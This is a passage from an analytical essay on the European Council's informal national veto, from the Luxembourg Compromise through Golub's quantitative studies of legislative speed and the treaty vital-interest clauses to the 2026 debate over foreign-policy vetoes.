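The number of votes may explain as much as the veto threat does. In the spring, France's only firm ally was Ireland, and together they had 13 votes, ten short of a blocking minority. By mid-September, Spain and Greece had also objected in writing to parts of the deal. The four states had 26 votes, enough to block it under the ordinary treaty rule without claiming a vital interest. France, Ireland and Germany could also have blocked it, with exactly 23 votes.

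These governments might not have voted against the agreement. The Christian Science Monitor's *Foreign Ministers Joust Over Farm Trade Reform* reported that none of France's partners appeared to support renegotiation. Still, France made the most progress once it had allies, and Meunier describes its threats but records no formal claim. Her argument is strongest on the decision to approve the trade agreement by consensus, because consensus gave every government a veto that the treaty did not provide.

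Even before the Blair House agreement, some ministers were unwilling to outvote France. The Independent reported that Ignaz Kiechle, who had claimed a vital interest for Germany over cereals in 1985, ruled out settling the Community's position by majority vote.

### British beef, 1996

Britain used a different method in its dispute over beef. In March 1996 the European Union banned exports of British beef because of BSE, a fatal cattle disease that had probably spread to people. In May the prime minister, John Major, announced that Britain would obstruct other European business until its partners agreed on a plan for lifting the ban. British ministers then blocked decisions that required unanimity, including some they supported. The policy ended after about a month, when European leaders at a summit in Florence accepted a framework for lifting the ban in stages.

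In 1996 Britain used formal vetoes, which needed no other government's support. Tony Blair, Major's successor, later counted only the claims of July 1978 and May 1982 as British uses of the Luxembourg Compromise (Hansard (1999)). The Compromise would not have helped in 1996. It could prevent the Council from taking a new decision, but the ban was already in force and Britain needed the others to agree to lift it. Continuing discussion until everyone agreed would have left British farmers unable to export in the meantime.

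Britain's tactic in 1996 resembled its attempt in 1982 to hold up farm prices to win a budget refund, since both times it blocked decisions to get its way on another subject. The other members could overrule Britain by majority in 1982 but not in 1996, when it chose to block decisions that required its consent under the treaty.

### Why the veto weakened

The governments' shared interest in the single market explains much of the return to majority voting. Young asked the Lords what use it was "to say no when our national interest is to say yes". Britain wanted to sell insurance in Germany, for example, and under unanimity a single government could keep that market closed. In December 1987 Chalker welcomed the growing use of majority voting because it would speed up a single market that Britain had long wanted (Hansard (1987)). A government with this much to gain from other laws could accept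 losing some votes.

If this explanation is right, the veto should have lasted longest where governments had the least to gain from each other's agreement. The known cases fit, since both Greece in 1988 and France in 1993 were defending farmers. But there are few of them, and agriculture had always produced the most open disputes. Ministers may also have continued to defer to colleagues over single-market laws without leaving a record.

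Enlargement gave the governments another reason to vote. Howe said in the summer of 1985 that it was "generally accepted" that a larger Community would have to vote more to avoid undue delays (Hansard). With twelve members, any of which could object, unanimity was harder to reach than with six. But enlargement did not always lead to more voting, since the states that joined in 1973 had favoured the veto.

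The 1986 enlargement also made the veto harder to defend by raising the number of votes needed to block a proposal. In the Community of ten, any four of the five governments that had declared their support for the veto in 1983 could block a proposal. In the Community of twelve, all five could still do so, but if either Britain or France left the group, the remaining four had only 21 votes and needed another ally.

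The new rules of procedure cannot have started the return to voting, because De Ruyt's figures show that votes had become more frequent well before 1987. The Greek case shows that ministers did not always use their new power to force a vote. That power probably mattered most for the routine objections that had once led a president to drop an item quietly, though there is least evidence for those cases.

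Article 100a(4) made it easier for governments to accept being outvoted on some laws. In Weiler's terms, it gave them a small, supervised exit from a common rule in return for some of their voice over its adoption. This worked for product standards, where one country could keep a stricter limit while the others went ahead. It did not help Greece or France, because a state could not use health grounds to opt out of a common farm price or a trade agreement, and each turned to the Luxembourg Compromise instead.

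## Whether the informal veto slowed lawmaking

The known vital-interest claims concern a handful of decisions, mostly about farming and fishing. But most historians and political scientists hold that the habit of waiting for unanimity paralysed Community lawmaking in general from 1966 until the Single European Act, a period they often call "Eurosclerosis" or the Community's "dark ages". *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision making* quotes Anthony Teasdale, who wrote in 1993 that hundreds of Commission proposals came to nothing because of this habit, usually without any formal vital-interest claim.

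The political scientist Jonathan Golub, in *In the Shadow of the Vote?* (1999), objected that no quantitative study supported this view. He was interested in the "shadow of the vote", or how the possibility of a vote affects ministers even when they never hold one. Ministers who know that a majority can outvote them have reason to settle early, so a Council that seldom votes may still be working under majority rule.

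This makes the number of votes a poor test, and the counts conflict. De Ruyt gives a figure of about seven votes a year in the late 1970s, but he joined the committee of ambassadors only in 1982, so the figure cannot come from his own experience. The Commission reported that majority voting had become "standard practice" by 1977, while a Council report from the same year noted only a slight increase.

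Golub measured how long laws took to pass. If every government had in practice been able to veto anything, laws that the treaty let a majority pass should have taken about as long as laws that required unanimity.

### The record of 1,262 directives

Golub studied *directives*, laws that set a goal and leave each state to reach it through its own legislation. He left out *regulations*, which apply directly in every state, because many of them are routine updates that the Council adopts in bulk. His data cover 1,262 directives that the Commission proposed between 1974 and 1995. By the end of 1996, the Council had adopted 1,006 of them, the Commission had withdrawn 121, and 135 were still pending.

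Directives proposed in 1974 took a median of 1,177 days from proposal to adoption, while those proposed in 1978 took 236 days. The Council adopted about forty directives a year in this period, and the backlog stayed stable. Golub concluded that lawmaking was highly efficient in the mid- and late 1970s, supposedly the worst years of the veto.

That is fair for 1978, but in 1974 a typical directive still took more than three years. The series starts in 1974, so it cannot show whether that year was unusually slow or the end of a long slow period that began with the Luxembourg Compromise.

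The improvement ended in 1979, when delays and the backlog began to grow and the Council adopted fewer directives. Golub dates the real Eurosclerosis to 1979–83. The Single European Act did not reverse the slowdown, even though more than 80% of newly proposed directives fell under majority voting by 1988. Delays rose somewhat for directives proposed between 1987 and 1991 and sharply for those proposed later, and the backlog grew by a seventh between 1986 and 1992.

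Golub also checked whether the Act had allowed ministers to pass old proposals that a veto had blocked. The median age of directives at adoption fell to its lowest point around 1987, when it should have been unusually high if ministers were finally outvoting the governments that had held proposals up. The median had jumped in 1982, when the Council cleared many old proposals without any change in the treaty.

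### How a coefficient of −1.36 becomes 74%

Medians alone cannot separate the effect of the voting rule from that of everything else that changed over these years. Golub therefore used *event history analysis* to study how long the Council took to adopt proposals. Medical researchers use the same method to study how long patients survive.

Event history analysis is useful here because some proposals were still pending when the study ended. Suppose the Council adopted one directive after 300 days, while another had been pending for 2,000. Leaving out the second would make the Council look faster than it was, and treating 2,000 days as its final time would also understate the delay. The method instead counts the second directive as taking at least 2,000 days.

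In Golub's model, a coefficient *b* changes the expected time to adoption by (e^b − 1) × 100 per cent. The coefficient for majority voting is −1.36, so:

e^−1.36 ≈ 0.26, and (0.26 − 1) × 100 ≈ −74%.

In 1974–79, a directive that would have taken 1,000 days under unanimity would have taken an estimated 260 or so under majority rules. This assumes that the other factors in the model, such as the size of the backlog and Parliament's role, stayed the same.

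| Factor | Coefficient | Change in expected time to adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rules instead of unanimity, 1974–79 | −1.36 | 74% shorter |
| Proposed in 1979 or later, under unanimity | 0.319 | 38% longer |
| Parliament has a second reading ("cooperation", from 1987) | 0.903 | 147% longer |
| Parliament can reject the law ("co-decision", from 1993) | 1.01 | 174% longer |
| Each extra proposal in the backlog | −0.007 | 0.7% shorter |

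On these results, the Single European Act did not speed up lawmaking overall because it moved many subjects to majority voting but also gave Parliament a second reading on most of them, which took time. The Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union in 1993, added a further stage. Golub found no sign that majority voting itself worked faster after the Act than before it.

Golub's 74% figure is strong evidence against the claim that ministers treated all proposals as though they needed unanimity. But he concedes that proposals under majority rules might have passed even faster without the Compromise. His comparison cannot measure that difference, because all the proposals he studied date from after 1966.

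The two groups are also hard to compare because the treaty's drafters kept unanimity for many subjects on which they expected governments to disagree. Some of the 74% may therefore reflect easier subjects rather than the threat of a vote.

### The slowdown after 1979

After 1979, the expected time to adoption rose by 38% under unanimity and by 362% under majority rules. Adding the model's coefficient for the additional slowdown under majority rules, 1.22, to the original −1.36 gives −0.14, so majority rules now shortened the process by only 13%. Adoption had become almost as slow under majority rules as under unanimity, as the common view predicts.

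Golub blames slower lawmaking on Margaret Thatcher, who became prime minister in 1979 and threatened to obstruct Community business until Britain got back some of its budget contributions. But the variable he used to test this covers every proposal from 1979 onwards, including those made after she left office in 1990. It would also reflect the effects of anything else that changed around 1979, such as the economic downturn after that year's oil crisis.

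Even if Golub is right about Thatcher, his explanation seems to require some kind of informal veto. Britain could not block a proposal alone under majority rules, so a stubborn British minister could delay laws this much only if he had allies or if the other governments hesitated to outvote him. They did outvote Britain over farm prices in 1982, but only after tolerating its objection for months.

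De Ruyt's count, which may be weak evidence, shows more votes in these same years. This is not necessarily a contradiction. Ministers may have voted more often because they were finding it harder to agree, and disputes that ended in a vote could still have taken a long time.

### Replies and corrections

Heiner Schulz and Thomas König (2000), in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, criticised Golub for studying only directives, which made up less than a fifth of the Community's legislative output. They also objected that he had not controlled for policy area or for the general trend over time. Their data cover 5,183 proposals made between 1984 and 1994 for directives, regulations and decisions (binding acts addressed to particular states or persons).

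Schulz and König nevertheless found that the voting rule had a larger effect than anything else they measured. Proposals under unanimity took more than 4.8 times as long as those under majority rules, so majority rules cut the time by about 79%. This reduction is close to Golub's estimate for the 1970s but far from his estimate of 13% for the years after 1979. Farm, trade, competition and single-market proposals moved faster than others, but the voting rule still had a large effect after they accounted for this. Giving Parliament a formal role almost quadrupled the time.

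Golub's critics Schulz and König accept the common view of the Compromise and describe the spread of majority voting after the Act as an effective reform. But their data cannot show how the Council worked in the 1970s, and they support Golub in showing no sudden improvement in 1987. The median time stayed at around 110 days for proposals made between 1984 and 1988, then rose to 392 days for those made in 1993.

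An earlier study, Sloot and Verschuren (1990), examined proposals from five years between 1975 and 1986 and found, as the common view predicts, that the voting rule had no effect on speed. Golub discounts this result, as do Schulz and König, because the study used ordinary regression, which deals badly with pending proposals. The objection is reasonable, but a better method might not have reversed the finding.

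*Analysing the Process of EU Legislative Decision-Making* (König, 2008) went further and challenged Golub's assumption that directives were the most contentious laws. The Council's agenda separates A-items, which ministers approve without discussion, from B-items, which they debate. In the period König examined before Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, ministers debated 133 regulations and 20 directives, or about 17% of each type. From 1987 to 1993, however, they debated 27% of directives and 16% of regulations, so his figures do not consistently support his challenge.

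Golub's data omit regulations, which matters more for studying the informal veto than for studying lawmaking in general. Ministers set farm prices by regulation, and in 1985 Germany claimed a vital interest to stop ten draft regulations. The data therefore exclude the kind of decision that led to the most open fights between governments about the veto.

König also doubted the Thatcher effect. He estimated governments' positions from party programmes and found that Britain rarely took an extreme position on trade or agriculture, though it did on the single market. In an earlier study of proposals from 1984 to 1999 (König 2007), he found that decisions took longer when governments' positions were further apart. Disagreement can slow the Council under any voting rule, so a slow period is not by itself evidence of a veto.

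Golub (2007), in *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making*, judged that the conclusions of all four studies that had used event history analysis were unreliable, which would include his own 1999 article. The main problem was that a factor's effect may grow or fade while a proposal is pending. He therefore used a more flexible model to reanalyse a larger set, which König describes as 1,669 directives from 1968 to 1998. He again found that majority voting made decisions faster and that a stronger Parliament made them slower.

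König reports that Golub and Steunenberg revised almost all of the other results in another 2007 article. They found that the Thatcher effect had reversed and begun to speed up adoption, which they attributed to her "new views" after the Fontainebleau summit of June 1984. They also found no difference between the effects of majority voting before and after the Single European Act. This contradicted Golub's other 2007 article but agreed with his 1999 result.

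The most secure finding is thus that the possibility of a majority vote speeds up decisions. Häge (2012) notes that studies with quite different samples and methods support it. Many of their other findings differ, and the Thatcher effect is too unstable to be a reliable explanation for the slowdown after 1979.

### The Paris summit of December 1974

At their Paris summit on 9 and 10 December 1974, the heads of government agreed to give up the habit of requiring unanimity on all questions. If that habit had been blocking laws, lawmaking should have become faster afterwards.

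All the governments wanted to end what a French note called an "abusive" use of the Luxembourg Compromise, but they disagreed about the wording. France, surprisingly, wanted a gradual return to majority voting and drafted the first text. Britain insisted on mentioning either the Compromise or vital interests, and Germany did not want to mention either. The final text mentioned the 1966 agreement without endorsing or rejecting it. Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, told Parliament afterwards that the leaders had not agreed to any change in how the Compromise was used.

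Golub and Michal Ovádek tested the summit's effects in *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision making*. They expected the Commission to propose more laws under treaty articles that allowed majority voting, the Council to accept this choice more often, and such laws to pass faster.

They began with customs duties on farm products. The Commission usually based its proposals on these duties on Article 43 of the treaty, which allowed a majority vote, but the Council preferred Article 28, which almost always required unanimity. In April 1975 the Commission proposed lowering duties on a long list of products. Klaus Meyer, a senior Commission official, argued in an internal memo that the summit declaration should help keep Article 43 as the legal basis, and he thought the prospect of a vote was already making Ireland more flexible.

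In June the Council adopted the measure under Article 28 anyway. Ireland had opposed several of the cuts, and the Council set the duty on mackerel at 15% instead of the proposed 12%, and the duty on herring at 12% instead of 8%. Italy had objected on bitter oranges, and the Commission dropped them from the proposal. The Netherlands would have preferred Article 43 but accepted Article 28 to get a quick agreement.

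Golub and Ovádek found the same pattern in all 28 farm-tariff proposals from 1973 to 1976. The Council moved ten of the eleven proposals under Article 43 to unanimity before the summit and nine out of ten afterwards. The median time to adoption for Article 43 proposals rose from 68 to 96 days, though there were too few proposals to draw a firm conclusion from that.

The main part of the study covers 1,616 proposals, 785 from the two years before the summit and 831 from the two years after it. Of these, 991 were regulations, 421 were decisions and 204 were directives. Golub and Ovádek followed the proposals until January 1981, before Greece's entry could affect the results.

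About 70% of the proposals were subject to majority rules, but their number and share both fell after the summit. The study measures speed by the *hazard rate*, the chance that the Council will adopt a proposal at a given moment if it has not already done so. Before the summit, majority rules raised this rate by nearly 30% after three weeks, 70% after three months and 125% after a year. The effect was much the same after the summit. For directives alone it may have weakened, but the evidence falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

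Golub and Ovádek detected no effect from the December 1974 declaration. Earlier writers had also concluded that it changed nothing, but they attributed this to the strength of the veto. Golub and Ovádek argue instead that there was nothing to renounce, because majority rules were already speeding up decisions before the declaration.

The hazard rates support the paper's case against a universal veto, but "nothing" is too strong. In the paper's own tariff cases, ministers repeatedly chose unanimity when the Commission had offered them a majority rule. The main models also do not control for policy area, so the results may still reflect differences between easy and hard subjects. The leaders gave up only the habit of seeking unanimity on *all* questions and left each government free to claim a vital interest, so the result does not show what would have happened if they had abolished such claims.

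### What the Community lost

Only about a fifth of the directives among the 1,616 proposals fell under majority rules. The rest required unanimity, which gave every government a formal veto, so the Luxembourg Compromise made no legal or practical difference to them. Much of the delay in building the single market before 1987 therefore came from the treaty's unanimity requirement.

Golub and Ovádek cite an internal Commission analysis, dated a few days before the Paris summit, that gives a rough idea of the informal veto's effect. It found only five proposals subject to majority voting that one or more states were improperly blocking by threatening a veto. The Commission wanted more voting, so it had little reason to understate the problem. Five is far fewer than the hundreds Teasdale reports, although the analysis describes one moment and his figure covers fifteen years.

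There is less evidence for the first years after 1966, when ministers voted least. Golub and Ovádek mention forthcoming work by Ovádek showing that the Community adopted far fewer laws during France's boycott, but that the boycott had no obvious lasting effect on adoption rates. That makes a sudden paralysis unlikely, but the veto may still have slowed lawmaking, since the Community might have passed many more laws in the late 1960s if ministers had begun voting on them.

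The veto could have blocked a few of the most important proposals among hundreds while barely changing the median decision time. Golub gave a fundamental banking law the same weight as a technical rule on fertilisers because he thought any ranking by importance would be too subjective.

He compared selected laws with a list that Claus-Dieter Ehlermann, a former Commission official, had published in 1990 to show how well the Single European Act was working. The table gives the number of months each law took from proposal to adoption. A plus sign marks proposals that were still pending.

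| Subject | Ehlermann, before the Act | Ehlermann, after | Golub, before | Golub, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, financial services, diplomas | 74–121 | 20–27 | 4–14 | 34–53 |
| Technical standards and vehicles | 27–82 | 13–14 | 6–12 | 40–97+ |
| Chemicals | 48 | 13 | 5 | 41+ to 75+ |

Ehlermann's examples suggest that the Act made lawmaking several times faster, while Golub's suggest that lawmaking became several times slower. Each man picked cases that supported his argument, so neither list settles how the Council treated important laws. Golub makes a better point when he notes how few documented cases there are of governments successfully demanding unanimity where a majority could have decided. Even Moravcsik's detailed history contains only a handful, all about farm policy in the late 1960s.

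Some blocked proposals may also be missing from the data. Golub's model uses 1,141 proposals, exactly the number that the Council had adopted or still had pending, so it seems to leave out the 121 that the Commission withdrew. The Commission withdrew proposals for many reasons, but any that it withdrew because a government had blocked them would be missing from the results.

A veto can also weaken a law instead of delaying it. Ireland got higher duties on mackerel and herring within about two months, which counts as a quick success in a study of speed. Schulz and König acknowledge that the content of laws is part of efficiency, but they leave it out because it is hard to measure.

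The Commission may never have proposed laws that it expected a government to veto. Such laws have no proposal date, so studies that measure the time from proposal to adoption cannot count them. Some evidence suggests that the Commission was not so easily discouraged. It kept sending farm tariffs to the Council under Article 43 although ministers nearly always changed the legal basis, and Golub found that it did not hold back new directives when the backlog grew. But these were mostly modest measures. The Commission had more to lose by proposing another plan as ambitious as Hallstein's in 1965, so its persistence over measures such as the duty on eels is weak evidence that it would have proposed one.

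## Vital-interest clauses written into the EU treaties

No written rule had protected Greece in 1988 or France in 1993 from being outvoted. From 1994, governments wrote several protections for outvoted states into European law, usually in return for more majority voting or to make enlargement acceptable.

### The Ioannina compromise

In early 1994 the European Union was preparing to admit Austria, Finland, Norway and Sweden. The Council then had 76 votes, and 23 were enough to block a proposal. The new members would bring the total to 90, and keeping the same proportion meant raising the blocking minority to 27 votes. Britain and Spain wanted to leave it at 23, because each would otherwise need more allies to stop a law it disliked.

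In March 1994 the foreign ministers reached a compromise at Ioannina, Greece. The blocking minority would rise, but the Council promised to keep negotiating with groups that could have blocked a law under the old figure. Norwegian voters then rejected membership, so the governments adjusted the thresholds for fifteen states with 87 votes in total. A Commission proposal now needed 62 votes to pass, and 26 could block it. If states with 23 to 25 votes announced that they would oppose a decision, the Council had to do all it could, "within a reasonable time", to find a solution that could pass with at least 65 votes.

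Suppose Britain, Germany and Denmark opposed a law. They had 10 + 10 + 3 = 23 votes.

| | Votes left to the others | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of twelve | 53 | 54 | Law fails |
| Council of fifteen | 64 | 62 | Law can pass |
| Council of fifteen, under Ioannina | 64 | 65 sought, 62 required | More talks, then the law can pass |

The president would have had to look for a version that at least one of the three could accept. Winning over Denmark would have been enough, since its three votes would have brought the total to 67. But if none of the three changed position, the other twelve could still have adopted the law with 64 votes.

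The ministers took the phrase "within a reasonable time" from the 1966 text, but they did not repeat France's view that discussion must continue until everyone agreed. They also kept the Council's legislative deadlines and its rules of procedure, under which eight of the fifteen ministers could demand a vote. The Ioannina Compromise therefore gave a large minority more time but no veto. Objectors needed only enough votes, and did not have to claim a vital interest or give any other reason.

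The arrangement ended when the Union changed its voting weights for the enlargement of 2004. Poland demanded something similar during the negotiations over the Lisbon Treaty, and the governments agreed on a new version in 2007. The Lisbon rules replaced voting weights with two requirements: a Commission proposal now needs the support of 55% of the member states, which is 15 of 27, representing at least 65% of the Union's population. Blocking a proposal on population takes at least four states with more than 35% of the population.

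Since April 2017, states with 55% of the population needed to block a law have been able to ask for more discussion. That is about 19% of the Union's population (0.55 × 35%). Germany falls slightly short of this alone but passes the threshold with Austria. A group can also qualify by the number of its states. The Council must try to meet the group's concerns within a reasonable time, but can then outvote it. A protocol to the treaties makes this obligation hard to remove, since the heads of government must reach a consensus before the Council can change it.

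### The foreign policy clause

Governments accepted a much stronger protection in foreign policy, where they had been less willing to allow majority voting. The Amsterdam Treaty, in force from May 1999, let the Council take some foreign policy decisions by qualified majority, mostly to carry out policies that governments had already agreed unanimously. But if a government declared that it would oppose such a decision for "important and stated reasons of national policy", the Council could not vote.

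Under the Amsterdam clause, once a government made the declaration, the treaty prevented the vote, so the government no longer needed a sympathetic president or colleagues willing to stay out of it. Couve had asked for almost exactly this in January 1966, and the other five governments had refused.

The Lisbon Treaty, in force since December 2009, kept the clause as Article 31(2) of the Treaty on European Union and changed "important" to "vital". It also added mediation by the High Representative, who runs the Union's foreign policy and chairs the foreign ministers' meetings.

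Suppose the Union has unanimously imposed sanctions on a foreign government, and the Council wants to add ten names to the list by an implementing decision. This needs only a qualified majority. One member state objects because a man on the list owns the refinery that supplies most of its fuel. The procedure would then run as follows:

1. The state's minister declares that it opposes the decision for vital reasons of national policy, and states them. The Council may not vote.
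2. The High Representative consults the state and looks for a solution it can accept, such as leaving the refinery owner off the list or giving the refinery time to find another supplier.
3. If this fails, the Council may decide by qualified majority to refer the matter to the European Council. It may also let the matter drop.
4. The heads of government can adopt the decision only unanimously, so the objecting state's own leader can still block it.

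The procedure makes an objection more visible and embarrassing, since a prime minister may have to defend it in front of 26 others, but the objecting state cannot be outvoted. It must give reasons, much as Geoffrey Howe proposed in 1985, yet nobody has the power to reject them as trivial or insincere. The Court of Justice is unlikely to do so either, because the treaties give it very little jurisdiction over foreign policy.

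The Amsterdam Treaty included a similar clause for *enhanced cooperation*, in which some member states adopt laws that bind only themselves. A state outside the group could stop the Council from authorising the cooperation by citing important reasons of national policy. The Nice Treaty weakened this protection in 2003. In most fields, a state could then only ask for a discussion among the heads of government, after which the Council could vote. A referral to the heads of government can therefore be a veto or only a delay, depending on what the Council may do afterwards.

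### The emergency brakes

The Lisbon Treaty moved two other sensitive subjects from unanimity to qualified majority voting and gave each an emergency brake.

Article 48 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers the social security of people who move between member states. A draft law might, for example, require the country where someone last worked to pay unemployment benefit for longer after that person leaves. A government can suspend the legislative procedure by declaring that the draft would affect important aspects of its social security system, including its cost, or upset the system's finances. The heads of government then discuss the draft. Within four months they can send it back to the Council, which resumes work and can vote. If they do nothing, or ask the Commission for a new proposal, the draft fails.

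The European Council normally decides by consensus, so the objecting state can usually prevent the others from sending the draft back. Under Article 48, it can then stop the draft by waiting for the four months to pass, whereas France had to boycott Council meetings to stop new policies in 1965.

Articles 82 and 83 cover criminal law. Article 82 lets the Union set minimum rules on evidence and on the rights of suspects and victims. Article 83 lets it define serious cross-border crimes, such as terrorism and human trafficking, and set minimum levels for their maximum penalties. A state can suspend a draft directive if it considers that the directive would affect "fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system". Ministers from common-law countries, for instance, might worry about rules of evidence designed for systems where judges lead the investigation.

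The heads of government again have four months to agree to send the draft back. If they cannot, nine or more states may go ahead among themselves without the authorisation that enhanced cooperation normally requires. The objecting state cannot stop them, but it keeps its own criminal law.

The criminal-law brake is a poor bargaining tool. A government that wanted a concession on the budget would gain little by suspending a directive on victims' rights, since the others could adopt the directive among themselves. A similar route led to the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes fraud against the Union's budget. Creating the office for the whole Union required unanimity, and several governments opposed it. After the European Council failed to agree, twenty states set up the office for themselves in 2017.

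No government is publicly known to have used either kind of emergency brake or formally invoked Article 31(2). Ministers may have softened drafts early because they knew a colleague could suspend the process. Or they may have kept seeking consensus out of habit, in which case the clauses changed little.

### How the written clauses differ from the informal veto

| Rule | Decisions covered | What an objecting state can do | How the dispute ends |
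|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 text | Any majority decision on a Commission proposal | Ask the others not to vote | No provision |
| Ioannina | Any majority decision | Obtain more talks, with enough allies | The Council may vote |
| Article 31(2) | The few foreign policy decisions open to majority voting | Prevent a vote alone, giving vital reasons | All heads of government agree, or there is no decision |
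| Article 48 | Social security of people who move | Suspend the draft alone | The heads send it back, or it fails |
| Articles 82 and 83 | Some criminal law | Suspend the draft alone | The heads send it back, or at least nine states go ahead |

The treaty clauses are most valuable to a state with little support from other members. Under a rule like Article 31(2) or Article 48, Britain would have needed no allies in 1982. In 1966 the six left open who judges whether an interest is serious enough. Under the treaty clauses the objecting state does, at least at first, without the Commission check that Article 100a(4) required.

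The known vital-interest claims concerned fish, farm prices and a trade agreement, but no emergency brake in the treaties applies to any of these subjects. In foreign policy, social security and criminal law, governments had a formal veto and kept part of it when majority voting was introduced. Agriculture had been subject to majority voting since 1966, so governments that wanted a brake there had no formal veto to give up in exchange. States outvoted over refugees and trade since 2015 had no such clause to invoke.

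### The "sovereignty safety net"

In 2023 twelve experts appointed by the French and German governments proposed extending this kind of protection. Their report, *Sailing on High Seas*, recommended that the Union move its remaining policy decisions from unanimity to qualified majority voting before it admitted new members. To make this easier to accept, they suggested a "sovereignty safety net" that would let a government have a decision referred to the heads of government if it believed the decision threatened a vital national interest.

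How much the safety net would protect a state depends on what the heads of government could do with the case. If they had to agree unanimously, the safety net would extend the Article 31(2) veto to many more subjects, and governments that can now veto without giving reasons would have to give them. If the Council could vote after the heads of government had discussed the case, the safety net would only delay a determined majority.

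The experts also wanted to change the required majority from 55% of states with 65% of the population to 60% of each. This would help small states, because a majority would need 17 governments instead of 15 and the large countries' populations would count for less.

### The letter of September 2026

The argument became more urgent because of Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister until he lost an election in April 2026. Earlier that year he blocked a €90 billion loan to Ukraine that EU leaders had already approved. Mediafax's *Adio, Veto!* recounts that his quarrel with Ukraine was over the Druzhba oil pipeline, not the loan.

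On 1 September, eleven governments called for limits on such vetoes in a letter to Kaja Kallas, the High Representative. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*, the signatories were Germany, which led the campaign, Austria, Belgium, Finland, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden, and Denmark. They still wanted consensus where possible but warned that, if it prevented action, "we will have legitimacy but no strength".

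They set out five principles, including a general appeal to loyal cooperation and solidarity and the use of *constructive abstention* instead of a veto. Under Article 31(1), a state that abstains and makes a formal declaration does not have to apply a decision, but accepts that it commits the Union. The others can go ahead unless the states abstaining in this way make up at least a third of the members and at least a third of the Union's population. Cyprus used this in 2008 to let the Union send a police and justice mission to Kosovo, which Cyprus does not recognise. Constructive abstention suits missions and aid better than sanctions, since the target can evade sanctions through a single member state that keeps trading with it.

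The eleven also asked governments not to tie foreign policy decisions to "substantially unrelated" matters. Britain's partners had objected to the same tactic in 1982, but they could outvote Britain. Most foreign policy decisions need unanimity, so governments can only ask the objector to show restraint.

The fourth principle was to look at ways to move from unanimity to majority voting under the existing treaties. Article 31(3) contains a *passerelle*, or bridging clause, which lets the European Council extend majority voting to more foreign policy decisions, except those with military or defence implications. The switch requires unanimity, so any government that wants to keep its veto can block it.

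Accounts of the last principle, on vital reasons, differ. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Частина країн ЄС закликає перейти до голосування кваліфікованою більшістю у зовнішній політиці*, a state would have to give substantiated vital reasons for blocking the switch to majority voting. Euractiv's *Les Allemands proposent un plan à l'UE pour contourner les vetos nationaux*, based on a draft of the letter, applies the principle to decisions already subject to majority voting. Euractiv's version is more likely, because the phrase it quotes closely follows Article 31(2). On that reading, the signatories were asking governments to take an existing duty seriously. A requirement to justify blocking the switch would be new, since Article 31(3) contains none.

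The signatories claimed that the legal framework for all five principles already existed. This made their plan easy to adopt, since nobody had to ratify anything, but it also meant that a government could ignore most of it. In this respect it resembles the declaration of the 1974 Paris summit.

### The smaller states' objections

Smaller members have good reason to value a formal veto, because it is the only rule that gives Malta as much weight as Germany. According to Euractiv, they see unanimity as a potential lifeline. Interfax-Ukraine reports that some small and Baltic countries fear they could no longer defend their interests against pressure from larger partners, and none of the three Baltic states signed the letter.

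Croatia's president, Zoran Milanović, said that accepting majority voting would be an "act of treason", according to the Croatian news site tportal. The prime minister, Andrej Plenković, said more mildly that unanimity protects national interests. Johann Wadephul, the German foreign minister, answered the sceptics by arguing on security grounds that unanimity could put the Union in existential danger. He added that twelve states now supported majority voting.

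Luxembourg, Denmark and Finland signed the letter and Italy and Poland did not, so the dispute does not simply divide large states from small ones. The eleven signatories, with a little over 60% of the Union's population, have neither the number of states nor the share of population needed for a qualified majority. Jan Muś, writing in EUalive's *CFSP*, regards the veto as a symptom of deeper differences between the members' political and economic situations. If he is right, majority voting would decide more disputes but would not make outvoted governments any readier to carry out the result. A Baltic government outvoted on policy towards Russia would still have reason to worry.

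Small states have not been the main users of the veto, however. Michal Ovádek, Golub's co-author on the Paris summit, has counted 48 vetoes since 2011, according to the broadcaster Africanews. Hungary cast 21 of them (44%) and Poland seven. Slovakia, the Netherlands, Austria and Greece came next, and Cyprus, Romania and Bulgaria each used a veto at least once. The Netherlands, Austria and Romania later signed the letter.

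These were formal vetoes, so the count is no evidence that the Luxembourg Compromise survived. Some formal vetoes also did not come from the treaties. In BiEPAG's *How to Overcome the Veto?*, Nikolaos Tzifakis points out that the treaties do not require unanimity for the intermediate steps in membership talks. The governments wrote that requirement into the negotiating framework for each candidate country.

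A count of vetoes also leaves out threats that worked. In June 2026 the Bulgarian prime minister, Rumen Radev, threatened to veto new sanctions on Russia because of three people on the list, including Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church. The Commission dropped Kirill and the owner of the oil company Lukoil, and Bulgaria let the package through, as 24 Chasa's *11 държави от ЕС искат край на ветото във външната политика* reports. According to e15's *Brusel chystá změnu veta. Ve hře jsou i práva nových členů*, France and Luxembourg, which both signed the letter, recently used the same leverage to get the Union to lift sanctions on certain Russian oligarchs.

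Member states continued to block EU action after Orbán left office. Euractiv reports that Hungary also held up Ukraine's progress towards membership under his successor, Péter Magyar. In the last week of August, Slovenia blocked a joint EU statement on Israeli settlements in the West Bank.

### The Commission's proposals of October 2026

The Commission took up part of the argument on 6 October, in proposals for preparing the Union for new members. It wants to use bridging clauses to introduce majority voting on sanctions, tax fraud and some energy taxes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members*. Under the proposals, ministers could also open each stage of membership talks by qualified majority, but admitting a country would still require unanimity.

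The Commission appears to have seen that governments would want something in return. *EU Roadmap for a Larger Union* (Albanian Daily News, 2026) reports that it mentions an "emergency brake" and the Ioannina mechanism as ways to protect essential national interests. A brake modelled on Article 31(2) would let one state stop a sanctions decision, so Hungary under Orbán could have continued much as before, as long as it gave a reason. But Ioannina would only delay the decision before the others could outvote that state, which is what the smaller states fear.

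The sceptical governments show little sign of agreeing. According to e15, the Union has never used the bridging clauses in the current treaties. Governments did use a similar clause in an earlier treaty, in December 2004, to bring much of asylum and border policy under majority voting, so unanimous consent to give up a veto is possible. Andrew Duff, a former member of the European Parliament, doubts that gentler methods will be enough, and argues in *If Enlargement Fails, So Will the Union* (2026) that more abstention would not prevent deadlock in the institutions as the Union grows.

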